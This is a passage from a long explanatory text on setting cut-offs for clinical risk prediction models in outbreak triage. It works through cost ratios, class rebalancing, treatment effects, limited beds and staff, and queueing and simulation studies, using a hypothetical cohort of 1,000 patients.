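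Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for requiring a sensitivity of 90%, since the same requirement can lead to very different cut-offs. The cost ratio it implies depends on the slope of the model's ROC curve, the plot of sensitivity against the false alarm rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) show in *Decision curve analysis revisited* that at the best cut-off this slope equals the odds against severe illness divided by the cost ratio. Between the cohort's middle and low cut-offs, sensitivity rises by 0.10 while the false alarm rate rises by 0.25, a slope of 0.4. The odds against severe illness are 9 to 1, so a hospital that insists on 90% sensitivity is acting on a cost ratio of 9/0.4, or 22.5:1.

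The F2 score, common in machine learning, combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, with more weight on sensitivity. It equals 5TP/(5TP + 4FN + FP), where TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, misses and false alarms. The cost ratio it implies depends on how well the model performs, and is 4:1, the ratio of the weights on misses and false alarms in the formula, only for a perfect model. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues show in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* that the best cut-off for F2 is one fifth of the highest F2 the model can reach. In the cohort, the highest F2 is 0.685, at the middle cut-off. A fifth of that is 0.137, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 6.3:1.

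A weaker model has a lower best score and a higher hidden ratio. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) describes the extreme case for the related F1 score, which weights sensitivity and positive predictive value equally. If a model carries no information, flagging everyone gives the highest F1.

If the cohort's sensitivities and specificities stayed the same while prevalence changed, the four habits would imply these ratios:

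| Habit | 4.8% severe | 10% severe | 20% severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest F2 score | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Highest Youden index | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 50 | 22.5 | 10 |

If a committee wanted a 10:1 weighting, the Youden index would come close at 10% prevalence, but only by coincidence. If the outbreak worsened and 20% of arrivals became severely ill, using the index would more than halve the weight on a missed patient. With a break-even probability and a calibrated model, the weight would stay at 10:1, and more patients would be flagged because more would have a risk above 9.1%.

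### Choosing the outcome and training the model

Costs can also enter before anyone picks a cut-off, starting with the choice of outcome. If developers count both death and admission to intensive care as "severe", the model treats them as the same event, and a single cost ratio has to cover both. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) compared such a combined outcome with death alone in 22,251 Dutch hospital patients with COVID-19. The combined outcome ranked patients under 70 higher and older patients lower than death alone did, because younger patients often went to intensive care and survived. Changing the cut-off later cannot undo this difference in ranking. A hospital that considers death much worse than a stay in intensive care would do better to predict the two separately and multiply each probability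 by its harm.

Developers can also adjust the training data. Severe cases are usually a small minority, so many developers balance the two groups before training. They may discard non-severe patients (undersampling), duplicate severe ones (oversampling) or create artificial severe patients by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). Giving severe cases more weight in training has much the same effect as duplicating them.

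Elkan showed that if a model will flag patients at 0.5, its developer can build in a cost ratio by dividing the number of non-severe patients in the training data by that ratio. At 10:1, the developer would keep 90 of the cohort's 900 non-severe patients. A developer who balances the groups equally keeps 100 and so has chosen 9:1, the same ratio as the Youden index, probably without knowing it. Elkan nevertheless recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities, because changing the balance has little effect on how standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

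Rebalancing also inflates those probabilities. Half the patients in the balanced cohort are severe cases, so the model estimates odds of severe illness that are nine times too high. Patients between the low and middle cut-offs have a true risk of 4.3%, but their predicted risk is about 29%. If the hospital then applies its 9.1% cut-off, it is in effect using a ratio of 90:1 and flags 455 patients instead of 220.

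The same inflation appeared in real data when van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues trained models on 2,695 women with ovarian tumours, 19% of them malignant (*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, 2022). Balancing the classes should have multiplied the predicted odds of malignancy by 4.2, and the balanced models overstated the odds by a factor of about 3.7 to 4.5. They ranked patients no better than the original model. At a cut-off of 0.5, balancing raised sensitivity from about 30% to 69–75%, but lowering the original model's cut-off had a similar effect without distorting the probabilities.

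Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. Balancing did not systematically improve discrimination and generally made calibration worse. For deaths in hospital among Norwegian sepsis patients, the AUROC stayed at 0.70 while the average squared error of the predictions more than tripled, from 0.067 to about 0.225. The one exception on ranking was low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but made the probabilities much worse.

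Findings conflict on how easily a developer can repair the damage resampling does to calibration. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that SMOTE did little harm to calibration in tree-based models and that undersampling did the most. A single recalibration step, which maps the model's outputs back to observed frequencies, removed the damage. But in simulations cited by Andersen and colleagues, Carriero and colleagues found that standard recalibration could not fully correct it. Published studies give a hospital little help in judging which finding applies to its own model. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies, and none reported a measure of calibration.

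A study's design can create the same imbalance. In an outbreak, researchers might run an expensive blood test on every severe patient but only on a sample of the mild ones. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested a breast cancer model on data sampled this way. The sampled data contained 18 times as many cancers as the model predicted, compared with 1.7 times in the full population. Counting each sampled patient as several unsampled ones brought the figure back to 1.7. This correction is reliable here because the researchers know how they drew the sample.

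Cost-weighted training is still sound in principle. Koyejo and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it leads to the best possible decisions, as does moving the cut-off. Weighting may have an advantage when a model cannot fit all patients well, since it can concentrate accuracy where the decision is close. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Net benefit as an objective function during development of machine learning algorithms*, propose training directly on net benefit, a measure that already includes the cost ratio, though they have only preliminary evidence that it helps. But in an outbreak, it probably matters more that a hospital can change a cut-off in minutes when the ratio changes, while a model trained with the old ratio has to be retrained.

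### Leaving some patients to a clinician

A model can leave some cases undecided. Gerevini, Maroldi and colleagues (2020), in *Prognosis Prediction in Covid-19 Patients from Lab Tests and X-ray Data*, built forests of decision trees to predict deaths among 2,015 patients at a hospital in Brescia, northern Italy. To avoid missed deaths, they put costs into the system in two places.

One was the F2 score, which they used to choose among thousands of settings for the forests. But each forest still labelled a patient "dead" or "alive" by whichever was more probable, a cut-off of 0.5, so choosing settings by F2 did not give the hospital control over the balance between misses and false alarms. They also averaged the F2 score for deaths with the F2 score for survivors, which penalises false alarms more than misses. In the cohort, F2 for severe cases alone is highest at the middle cut-off. The average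 of the two is slightly higher at the high cut-off (0.782 against 0.779), which misses 25 more severe patients. In Brescia, the forests for the first, worst phase of the outbreak missed several deaths. Gerevini and colleagues put this down to scarce test results, but the cut-off of 0.5 may have been another cause. The forests for the calmer phase missed very few deaths, partly because fewer patients died, but raised many false alarms in the first days of a stay.

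The other place was an "uncertain" class for patients about whom the system made no prediction, because neither "dead" nor "alive" was probable enough. During training, an algorithm tried a series of minimum probabilities and kept the one with the best score among those that left no more than 25% of patients unclassified. For predictions on the second day in the worst phase, the F2 score rose from 77.1% to 80.1%, with 18.3% of patients uncertain. On the sixth day it rose from 68.7% to 75.9%, and four patients whom the system would have missed were classed as uncertain instead.

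Those gains are partly an effect of the scoring, which leaves out the uncertain patients. About one patient in five still needed a decision, and the scores do not include the errors that doctors would make on them. Another problem is that the uncertain class collects patients whose risk is near 50%, where the decision is close only if the two errors are equally bad. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the close decisions are near 9%, and the Brescia system would label a patient with a 9% risk of death "alive" with 91% confidence.

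The cost ratio shows which patients are most worth a doctor's time to review. At 10:1, if reviews were always correct, reviewing the 124 patients between the middle and high cut-offs would prevent 99 false alarms, or 0.80 per review. Reviewing the 235 patients just below the middle cut-off would prevent ten misses, worth 0.43 of a false alarm per review. Among the 545 patients with the lowest risk, each review would be worth only 0.09. Doctors make mistakes, so the true values are lower, but the order should hold if doctors are about equally accurate in each group. A hospital with time for about 120 reviews should start with the patients just above the middle cut-off.

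### Patients whom treatment saved

Training data record what happened to patients under the care they received. If doctors recognised that some patients were in danger and treated them successfully, the records show good outcomes, and a model trained on those records rates similar patients as low risk. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

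Suppose 15 of the cohort's 235 patients between the low and middle cut-offs avoided severe illness only because doctors gave them early oxygen. The group had ten recorded severe cases, a risk of 4.3%. Without the oxygen it would have had 25, or 10.6%, which is above the break-even probability for 10:1. A hospital that relied on the model would flag none of these patients. If they then got no early oxygen, 15 more would become severely ill, even though the model was perfectly calibrated to its data.

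The break-even rule therefore needs the risk a patient would face without the care the flag triggers. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) distinguishes four ways to define risk when some patients start treatment later, and finds that only this hypothetical untreated risk can guide the decision to treat. "Untreated" means without the care in question, so if a flag leads to intensive care, the hospital needs the risk on an ordinary ward with the usual drugs. A high untreated risk still does not prove that treatment would help, which matters most when a hospital is deciding whom to refuse.

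None of the 33 early COVID-19 models that Prosepe and colleagues reviewed estimated untreated risk, and 21 came with a recommendation to use them for treatment decisions although their analysis did not suit that purpose. The estimated risk also depends a good deal on how it is defined. For a 75-year-old man with two other conditions, the Dutch data gave a 33% risk of dying on the ward before any transfer to intensive care, a 40% risk of dying under the care of the time, and a 46% risk of either dying or entering intensive care.

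The fourth figure, his risk of dying if intensive care did not exist, should have been higher than 40%, but it came out at 39%. Prosepe and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's lack of breathing rates and oxygen levels. Doctors presumably sent the sickest patients to intensive care, and without those measurements the analysis could not separate the effect of intensive care from the effect of being sicker. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but van Geloven and colleagues note that they are usually small and enrol a narrow range of patients.

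*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* shows that a good estimate of untreated risk looks too high when researchers check it on treated patients, because patients whom treatment saved count as false alarms. A hospital that responded by lowering the predictions would again underestimate untreated risk. The most useful precaution is to record the breathing rate and oxygen level that doctors act on at triage, and later when each treatment starts, because without those records nobody can tell patients whom treatment saved from those who were never in danger.

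## Choosing the cut-off when the number of beds is fixed

At a cost ratio of 10:1, the break-even rule flags the 220 patients above the middle cut-off. If the hospital has only 100 beds for the cohort of 1,000, at least 120 flagged patients go without a bed. Capacity is called binding when, as here, the model flags more patients than there are beds. For simplicity, assume that staff decide about all 1,000 patients together and that each bed serves one patient. A false negative here is a severely ill patient without a bed, whether or not the model flagged them, and a false positive is a patient in a bed who would have recovered without it.

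### Why the two errors stop trading off

If all K beds are full, everyone in them is either a true positive (TP) or a false positive (FP), so

TP + FP = K

If S patients are severely ill, the number without a bed (FN) is S − TP. Substituting for TP gives

FN = S − K + FP

The hospital can't change the number of severely ill patients (S), and the number of beds (K) is fixed, so each extra false positive adds exactly one false negative. With 100 severely ill patients in the cohort and 100 beds, the number of false positives equals the number of false negatives. For example, if 39 beds go to patients who don't need them, 39 severely ill patients have no bed.

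While beds were free, a committee could accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer severe patients. A full hospital can't make that exchange. If a false positive does one unit of harm and a false negative does R units, the total harm is

R × (S − K) + (R + 1) × FP

The choice of patients affects only the number of false positives (FP), so the best choice minimises FP, whatever the value of R. A committee member who favours a ratio of 5:1 should therefore want the same 100 patients in the beds as one who favours 50:1. The number of those patients who turn out to be severely ill depends on how well the model ranks patients.

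### Filling beds by arrival or by risk

Many hospitals would give beds to flagged patients in order of arrival until the beds ran out. If severe and non-severe patients arrive in a random order, the proportion of severe patients in the beds is then the same as in the flagged group. At the low cut-off, 95 of 455 flagged patients are severely ill, so 100 beds hold about 21 of them.

| How the hospital fills 100 beds | Patients flagged | Severe patients in a bed | Severe patients without one |
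|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off, order of arrival | 455 | 21 | 79 |
| Middle cut-off, order of arrival | 220 | 39 | 61 |
| High cut-off, order of arrival | 96 | 60 | 40 |
| Highest predicted risk first | any number | 61 | 39 |

The low cut-off misses the fewest severe patients when beds are available, but when beds are short and filled in order of arrival, it leaves the largest number of severe patients without one. If the hospital instead fills beds in order of predicted risk, highest first, they go to the 96 patients above the high cut-off and then to four from the next group, whose risk is about 20%. In that case 61 severe patients get beds whatever the cut-off, 22 more than with order of arrival at the middle cut-off.

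Ranking also protects against some calibration errors. If every predicted risk is a third of the true risk, the order of patients stays the same, and so do the 100 who get beds. But staff can rank only patients they can compare at the same time, and in an outbreak patients arrive over days. A hospital that must admit in order of arrival can get nearly the same result by raising the cut-off until the number of flags roughly matches the number of beds. The high cut-off does this, and it gives beds to only one fewer severe patient than full ranking does.

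Matching the number of flagged patients to the number of beds works less well if patients can get a bed without a flag. Suppose doctors also request beds for one in ten unflagged patients, chosen without regard to risk. At the high cut-off, this adds 90 requests, only four of them for severe patients. If beds are assigned first come, first served, about 34 severe patients then get one, instead of 60.

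Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of crowding out in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. In their model, flagged people are more likely to request service, but unflagged people sometimes request it too, and the provider allocates places at random when requests exceed capacity. The best cut-off always flags at least enough people to fill the places. Sometimes it flags more, because extra requests from high-risk people reduce the share of places that go to unflagged people. In one example, 20 places serve 100 people, each with a 60% chance of requesting service if flagged and 10% if not. Flagging the top 20% produces exactly 20 requests, but flagging the top 30% does better by about 1% on the paper's figures. The difference is much larger when requests would fill the places even if nobody were flagged. Matching flags to capacity would then mean flagging nobody, which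 lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit in their calculations.

If staff instead rank all requests by score, low-risk requests no longer take places from high-risk ones. Chan and colleagues found that flagging everyone can then be the best policy, because the only remaining danger is leaving a place unfilled.

A model's AUROC is an imperfect measure of how useful it is in a full hospital, because it averages over cut-offs that the hospital would never use. In a simulation based on sepsis records from eight New York hospitals, Chan and colleagues compared two models, each at its best cut-off. With the lower-AUROC model (0.806 against 0.826), as many as 22.8% more patients who needed timely care received it. A hospital with 100 beds that can rank patients should compare models by how many severe cases each includes among the 100 patients it ranks highest.

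### The displacement cost

The break-even rule can be adapted to a full hospital by subtracting the benefit that someone else loses when a patient takes a bed. If a missed case does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, giving a bed to a patient with risk p avoids an expected harm of 10p and adds an expected harm of 1 − p, so the benefit before that subtraction is 11p − 1.

When beds are full, the displacement cost is the expected harm to the patient who loses a place because someone else holds it. With 100 beds and patients ranked by risk, the patient on the margin has a risk q of about 20%. Going without a bed costs this patient 2.0 units of expected harm from a miss and spares 0.8 units from a false alarm, so the displacement cost is about 1.2 units. Another patient should take the bed only if their own gain is larger:

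11p − 1 > 11q − 1, which simplifies to p > q

For any other cost ratio, R + 1 replaces 11 on both sides and cancels in the same way. The right cut-off is the risk of the lowest-risk patient who gets a bed, which is about 20% here, compared with 9% if the 10:1 ratio alone had set it. The triage nurse should flag the patient with a 14% risk when beds are free, but that patient should not get one of these 100 beds.

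Adjusting the cost ratio gives the same result. A flagged patient occupies a bed whether the flag was right or wrong, so the harm of displacing another patient counts in both cases, in line with Elkan's warning about measuring harms from one baseline. This reduces the benefit of finding a severe patient from 10 units to 8.8 and raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 unit to 2.2. The ratio becomes 4:1, so the break-even probability is 20%. The earlier example, in which a filling hospital's ratio dropped from 30 to 7.5, counted displacement only for false alarms. Counting it for correct flags as well would give 6.75.

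The displacement cost depends on how many beds there are. At 10:1, with patients ranked by risk, the cohort gives these figures:

| Beds | Cut-off | Displacement cost, in false alarms | Severe patients in a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5% | 5.9 | 31 |
| 100 | 20.2% | 1.2 | 61 |
| 200 | 20.2% | 1.2 | 81 |
| 250 | 9.1% | 0 | 85 |

Once 220 beds are filled, the next patient has a risk of only 4.3%. Giving that patient a bed would do more expected harm than good, so the last 30 of the 250 beds should stay empty, and the 10:1 ratio again sets the cut-off rather than the number of beds. At a ratio of 40:1, 455 patients should get beds, so the number of beds would set the cut-off in a hospital with fewer than 455.

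*Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) proves a general version of this rule for treatments under a limited budget. If the budget can't cover everyone whom treatment would help, the best policy sets a higher threshold and spends the whole budget, which may require a random draw among people exactly at the threshold. In the cohort, only four beds are left for the 124 patients with a risk of about 20%, so staff would need a lottery or more information to choose among them. A real model would usually separate these patients further, so the four with the highest predictions would get the beds and the cut-off would probably be somewhat above 20%.

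A full hospital can make the same comparison among patients who already have beds. The policy in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) discharges patients in order of readmission risk, lowest first, and stops when the expected cost of the next discharge exceeds the cost of crowding. The decision about any one patient therefore depends on who else is in the hospital. Sunada and Izumi (2025) point out in *Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints* that a planner with limited places has to coordinate decisions across the whole population.

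### Net benefit after the beds run out

Evaluating a model without considering the number of beds can lead to the wrong cut-off. Net benefit, a common measure, is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by the odds of the break-even probability, all divided by the number of patients assessed. At 10:1, the weight is one tenth. The middle cut-off then has a net benefit of 85 − 13.5, or 71.5 per 1,000 patients, as long as every flagged patient gets a bed.

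Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the amount that a hospital can achieve with limited resources the realized net benefit, and they provide formulas for it. For the cohort, it is enough to count only the patients who get a bed:

realized net benefit = (TP in beds − FP in beds ÷ R) ÷ patients assessed

If the hospital admits flagged patients in order of arrival, the bed limit reduces the numbers of true and false positives admitted by the same proportion. The realized net benefit is then the ordinary net benefit multiplied by the share of flagged patients who get a bed. At the middle cut-off, 100 of 220 flagged patients get a bed, so the net benefit falls from 71.5 to 32.5.

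| Cut-off | Net benefit per 1,000, enough beds | Realized, 100 beds by order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.0 | 13.0 |
| Middle | 71.5 | 32.5 |
| High | 56.4 | 56.4 |

The high cut-off is the worst of the three when there are enough beds, but by far the best when there are 100 beds. Filling the beds in order of predicted risk gives 56.9, so limited capacity still removes 14.6 of the original 71.5 even when staff follow the model's ranking exactly.

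Singh and colleagues used a hypothetical model for intensive care admission in four case studies. They distinguish an absolute limit, such as only three intensive care beds, from a relative one, where the hospital can add places at a higher cost. In their example of a relative limit, staff can convert surgical beds to intensive care for very high-risk patients. Converting beds recovered some of the lost benefit but carried a higher penalty for each false positive.

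Suppose the hospital in the cohort can convert 120 surgical beds, enough for the rest of the 220 flagged patients. About 24 of these 120 patients are severely ill and 96 are not. If a false positive in a converted bed is twice as harmful as in an ordinary one, conversion adds about 5.0 to the realized net benefit and recovers a third of the loss. If it is three times as harmful, conversion reduces the net benefit by 4.5. The hospital should convert beds for this group only if a false positive in a converted bed is less than about 2.5 times as harmful as in an ordinary one. Conversion would be justified at a higher level of harm for patients with a higher risk, so it makes sense to reserve converted beds for them.

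Experience from COVID-19 suggests that many capacity limits are relative. In a presentation summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (2024), Pascal Crépey noted that hospitals had expanded intensive care and transferred patients to one another, so capacity was less fixed than it first seemed. An analysis that assumes an absolute limit can therefore underestimate what a model could achieve. Singh and colleagues point out that a hospital can calculate realized net benefit before the model guides any care, so it could compare plans for extra beds.

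### When staff time is the limit

Staff can be the limit even when beds are free. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) studied a model at Stanford Hospital that predicts death within 12 months. A high predicted risk prompts advance care planning, a conversation about what care a patient would want if they became too ill to decide. A palliative care nurse reviewed patients' records without seeing the predictions and judged 29.2% of the patients suitable for this planning. The model generally ranked those patients above the others, with an AUROC of 0.86.

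The researchers then simulated 5,000 days of admissions, averaging 9.4 patients a day, by repeatedly sampling 178 of the reviewed cases. They valued each outcome by its effect on healthcare spending. By their figures, a conversation with a suitable patient saved $8,472 and one with an unsuitable patient wasted $3,324, a cost ratio of about 2.5:1.

If staff had time for only one conversation a day, the hospital achieved just under half of the best-case benefit. Each added conversation helped less, and five a day brought nearly all of the benefit, because few days had four or more patients who needed one. The simulation probably understates the effect of short staffing, since it counted only correctly flagged patients towards the daily limit. In a real clinic, false alarms would also use up slots that suitable patients needed.

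With three conversations a day, and with some patients refusing and others leaving before staff could finish, the hospital achieved about two thirds of the best-case benefit. Reaching half of the missed patients after discharge raised this to 76%. At every starting level of staffing, adding this outpatient service increased the benefit more than adding one hospital conversation a day. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on using spending to measure benefit and on one nurse's judgement of who was suitable.

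Follow-up could be valuable in an outbreak for the same reason. If 100 beds are given to the patients at highest predicted risk, 120 patients above the middle cut-off have no bed, and 24 of them will become severely ill. If daily calls and home oxygen checks caught half of those 24 in time, they would help as many severely ill patients as 60 extra beds would. This comparison is optimistic because a patient caught later may do worse than one admitted from the start, but calling 120 people is much easier than opening 60 beds.

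Warning systems on wards face the same limit, because each alert uses staff time whether it is right or wrong. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends setting alert thresholds with beds and staff in mind. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that clinicians agree on an alert budget before developers train the model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, for 120 scores a day. If staff can handle two alerts a day, the cut-off must flag no more than 1.7% of scores.

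The example also requires at least one alert in three to be useful, which means staff accept no more than two false alarms for each useful alert. Setting that limit again requires a judgement about how much false alarms matter compared with missed cases. A unit with time for two alerts a day might still prefer one if the second would almost always be wrong.

### What the cost ratio still decides

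Any ratio above about 4:1 selects the same patients for 100 beds. Below that, patients with a 20% risk are not worth placing in a bed, and the hospital should leave four beds empty. So the ratio hardly affects who gets the existing beds, but it greatly affects how many beds to open.

With 100 beds full, the next bed would go to a patient with a 20% risk of severe illness. If a missed case does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm (10:1), the net benefit of that bed equals avoiding 1.2 false alarms, the same as the harm from displacement. At 30:1, the net benefit is 5.2. Suppose that staffing each extra bed takes a nurse from another ward and does as much harm there as two false alarms. A hospital with a 10:1 ratio should then stay at 100 beds. One with a 30:1 ratio should open 120 more, which would provide beds for 24 additional severe patients. It should stop there because the net benefit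 of the next bed would be only 0.3.

A health service can also estimate the cost of a shortage in money. In *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations*, Wright, Newman and Payne (2021) estimated what three obstacles to a genetic test for lung cancer cost the English health service, valuing a quality-adjusted life year at up to £50,000. Together the obstacles removed 83% of the test's potential benefit, or about £5.3 million a year, which is also the most it would be worth paying each year to remove all three. Most of the loss came from hospitals not knowing how the service paid for testing, and very little came from the mix of local and central laboratories. Before paying for more beds, a hospital short of places should check in the same way whether beds are what actually limits it.

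Instead of adding beds, a hospital could improve its prediction model. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared the gains from a small increase in places and a small improvement in prediction. In a standard statistical model, the advantage of adding places grows as they become scarcer, provided the predictions already explain some of the variation in benefit. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about finding the people in greatest need. When there are no more places than people in greatest need, and the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variance, a small increase in places helps at least as much as a small improvement in prediction.

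Neither result shows whether adding beds or improving the model is cheaper, and Perdomo factors both costs into the comparison before drawing a conclusion. In the cohort, ten more beds would give two more severe patients a place. A model that put 63 severe patients in its top 100 instead of 61 would do the same without any new beds. If a quick oxygen measurement could improve the ranking that much, it would probably be the better purchase.

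Cost ratios also matter again for choosing patients when some would gain more from a bed than others. So far, the example has assumed that every severely ill patient in the cohort gains the same amount. Suppose that those above the high cut-off gain only a fifth as much as those in the next group, because many are already too ill for treatment to change the outcome. The top group's cost ratio is then 2:1, while the next group's stays at 10:1. A bed for a patient in the top group is worth 0.9 of a false alarm on average, compared with 1.2 in the next group, even though the top group's risk is three times as high.

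The hospital should then fill its 100 beds from the second group. It would admit only 20 severe patients instead of 61, but the total gain would be about 122 units instead of 89. Counting only the severe patients in beds would make this better policy look worse. The top group should come first only if its severe patients gain at least about a quarter as much from a bed as those in the second group.

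Perdomo therefore ranks people by the expected improvement from treatment, not by risk. *SCCM guidelines for allocation of critical care resources* reports that the Society of Critical Care Medicine also keeps likelihood of benefit as a basis for intensive care admission when demand exceeds capacity. The system in *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026) estimates how much each patient would gain from each available service, recommends a service only if the gain is above a minimum, and then allocates the limited places. When it has too little evidence about a patient, it refers the case to a professional.

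Estimating benefit is much harder than estimating risk, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without a bed. The Society's panel found little high-quality evidence for many of its questions about triage, and a hospital facing a new disease will have even less. The hospital can still ask clinicians to compare how much a bed would help a severely ill patient in each risk group. These relative gains matter more than the overall level of the cost ratio. Doubling both ratios in the example, to 4:1 and 20:1, still puts the second group first.

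## Adjusting the cut-off as patients arrive and beds turn over

In the worked example, the 100 beds went to the right patients because staff could rank all 1,000 at once. In a real outbreak, a doctor with one free bed and a patient at 20% risk has to decide without knowing who will arrive tomorrow. Giving this patient the bed may leave none for a sicker one, but holding it may leave it empty for days.

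### Filling a bed now or holding it for someone sicker

Suppose the cohort arrives at random over 100 days, ten patients a day, and each patient who gets a bed keeps it for ten days on average. Ten beds then provide at most 100 stays, as many as the 100 beds did before. Patients who find the unit full go to an ordinary ward and stay there. Standard queueing formulas give the number of severe patients who get a bed, out of 100:

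| Who gets a free bed | 10 beds | 15 beds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the middle cut-off | 36 | 53 |
| Only patients above the high cut-off | 48 | 58 |
| Patients above the high cut-off, plus the next group (20% risk) when at least five beds are free | 48 | 62 |

With the high cut-off, 60 severe patients got beds when staff could treat the cohort as one batch. Only 48 now get beds, because arrivals bunch together. The ten-bed unit turns away a fifth of the patients above the cut-off, even though more than two of its beds are empty on average.

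Keeping those beds empty is still right. If one missed case counts as much as 10 false alarms, giving a bed to a patient with a 20% risk does as much good as avoiding 1.2 false alarms, compared with 5.9 for an average patient above the high cut-off. Admitting the lower-risk patient is therefore worthwhile only if it has less than about a 21% chance of later keeping out someone from the top group. With ten beds, the chance is higher than that even when half the unit is empty. With 15 beds, five free beds are enough of a reserve, and the third rule does best. So the cut-off should depend on how many beds are currently free as well as on how many the hospital has.

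A target for average occupancy is a poor guide for adjusting the cut-off. *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using Mt/Gt/∞ Queueing Models* (2025) describes a common rule that intensive care units should stay below 85% occupancy on average, but argues that fixed rules don't account for changing demand and short periods of overload. The ten-bed unit with the high cut-off meets this rule, with an average occupancy of 77%, but still turns away one flagged patient in five.

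### Why length of stay counts as much as risk

A bed that one patient holds for 20 days could have served several others. Suppose a patient above the high cut-off needs a bed for 20 days and gains 5.9, or 0.29 per day, while a patient with a 20% risk needs one for three days and gains 1.2, or 0.41 per day. Over 60 days, one bed could serve three of the sicker patients, for a total gain of about 18, or 20 of the others, for about 24.

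The second total is achievable only if enough patients arrive to keep the bed in use. In *Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds in Periods of High Demand*, Ouyang, Argon and Ziya (2020) worked out which patient should get the bed in a unit that has only one. A patient who gains more both in total and per day should always get it. If one patient gains more in total and the other more per day, the choice depends on how often new patients arrive. With the figures above, the choice changes at about one arrival every two and a half days under their formula. If patients arrive less often than that, the bed would stand empty between short stays, so the sicker patient should have it.

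Ouyang and colleagues proved that when a unit has several beds, the best choice between two patients can also depend on who is already there. If most of the current patients will leave soon, a bed will open up anyway, so it matters less that one candidate would stay for weeks. Ouyang and colleagues also proved that no bed should stand empty while a patient is waiting, provided intensive care improves every patient's chances. Their model assumes that staff can move a patient to the ward when a sicker one arrives, so hospitals that can't do this should still keep some beds in reserve.

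They then compared seven admission rules in a simulated 20-bed unit over 36 weeks, with an influenza surge in the middle 12. The best overall was a simple rule that ranks patients by the gain in survival from intensive care divided by expected length of stay. Its lead over ranking by gain alone was clearest when the unit was busiest. It also beat a version that sorted patients into only two severity classes, so more detailed information about patients improved the results.

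The weak point is the estimate of how much intensive care improves survival. Canadian data from the 2009 influenza pandemic supplied the death rate in intensive care (17%) and the average stay (12 days), but nobody knew how the same patients would have fared on a ward. The researchers drew the ward figures at random within limits, and they warn against firm practical conclusions. The ranking rule is promising, but a hospital would need its own estimate of the survival benefit.

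### A simulated surge in South Korea

Formulas like these require steady arrivals or a very simple model of patients. For a surge that rises and falls, a hospital can use discrete-event simulation, which tracks beds and follows each simulated patient through arrival, admission and discharge. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2021) used one to set the cut-off of a severity model in *Optimal Triage for COVID-19 Patients Under Limited Health Care Resources*.

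The model was built from the records of 5,601 South Korean patients with confirmed COVID-19, of whom 271, or 4.8%, became severely ill. A version with 17 inputs ranked patients almost as well as one with all 37, with an AUROC of 0.963 against 0.965. At a specificity of 90%, it flagged 88% of severe patients, and 31% of its flags were correct.

The simulation used this smaller version. It assigned each simulated patient to be severe or not severe at the observed prevalence, then drew a predicted risk from the model's actual outputs for patients of that kind, so it reproduced the model's mistakes. Patients with a predicted risk above the cut-off went to intensive care if one of 504 beds was free. Everyone else went to a general ward.

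Severe patients died with a probability of 50.7% in intensive care and 99% outside it, and all other patients survived wherever they were. Kim and colleagues divided the deaths into three types:

- deaths despite intensive care
- deaths of flagged patients for whom there was no bed
- deaths of severe patients whom the model had not flagged

A low cut-off fills the unit with patients who don't need it, so more people die because no bed is free, while a high cut-off misses more of the severe cases. The best cut-off is the one that results in the fewest total deaths.

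The researchers simulated surges in a population of 60,000 with a standard epidemic model. They varied the reproduction number, which is how many people each case infects at the start. For each surge, they compared the best cut-off with 0.013, the cut-off that maximises the Youden index.

| Reproduction number | Best cut-off | Death rate at best cut-off | Reduction in deaths against the Youden cut-off |
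|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2.5% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 4.2% | 6.9% |

For four real patterns of patient arrivals in South Korea between February 2020 and February 2021, the best cut-offs ranged from 0.01 to 0.24, and deaths fell by between 4.7% and 29.8%.

### Why the gain is largest in intermediate surges

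In the mildest surge, most severe patients get a bed at either cut-off. The best cut-off is close to the Youden one, and there is little to improve.

In the most severe surges, the unit fills up whatever the cut-off. Patients arrive so close together that each bed can serve only one or two severe patients before the peak passes. Raising the cut-off still puts the right people in those beds, but most severe patients don't get a bed. A patient who would have been flagged but died for lack of a bed still dies on the ward, now without being flagged.

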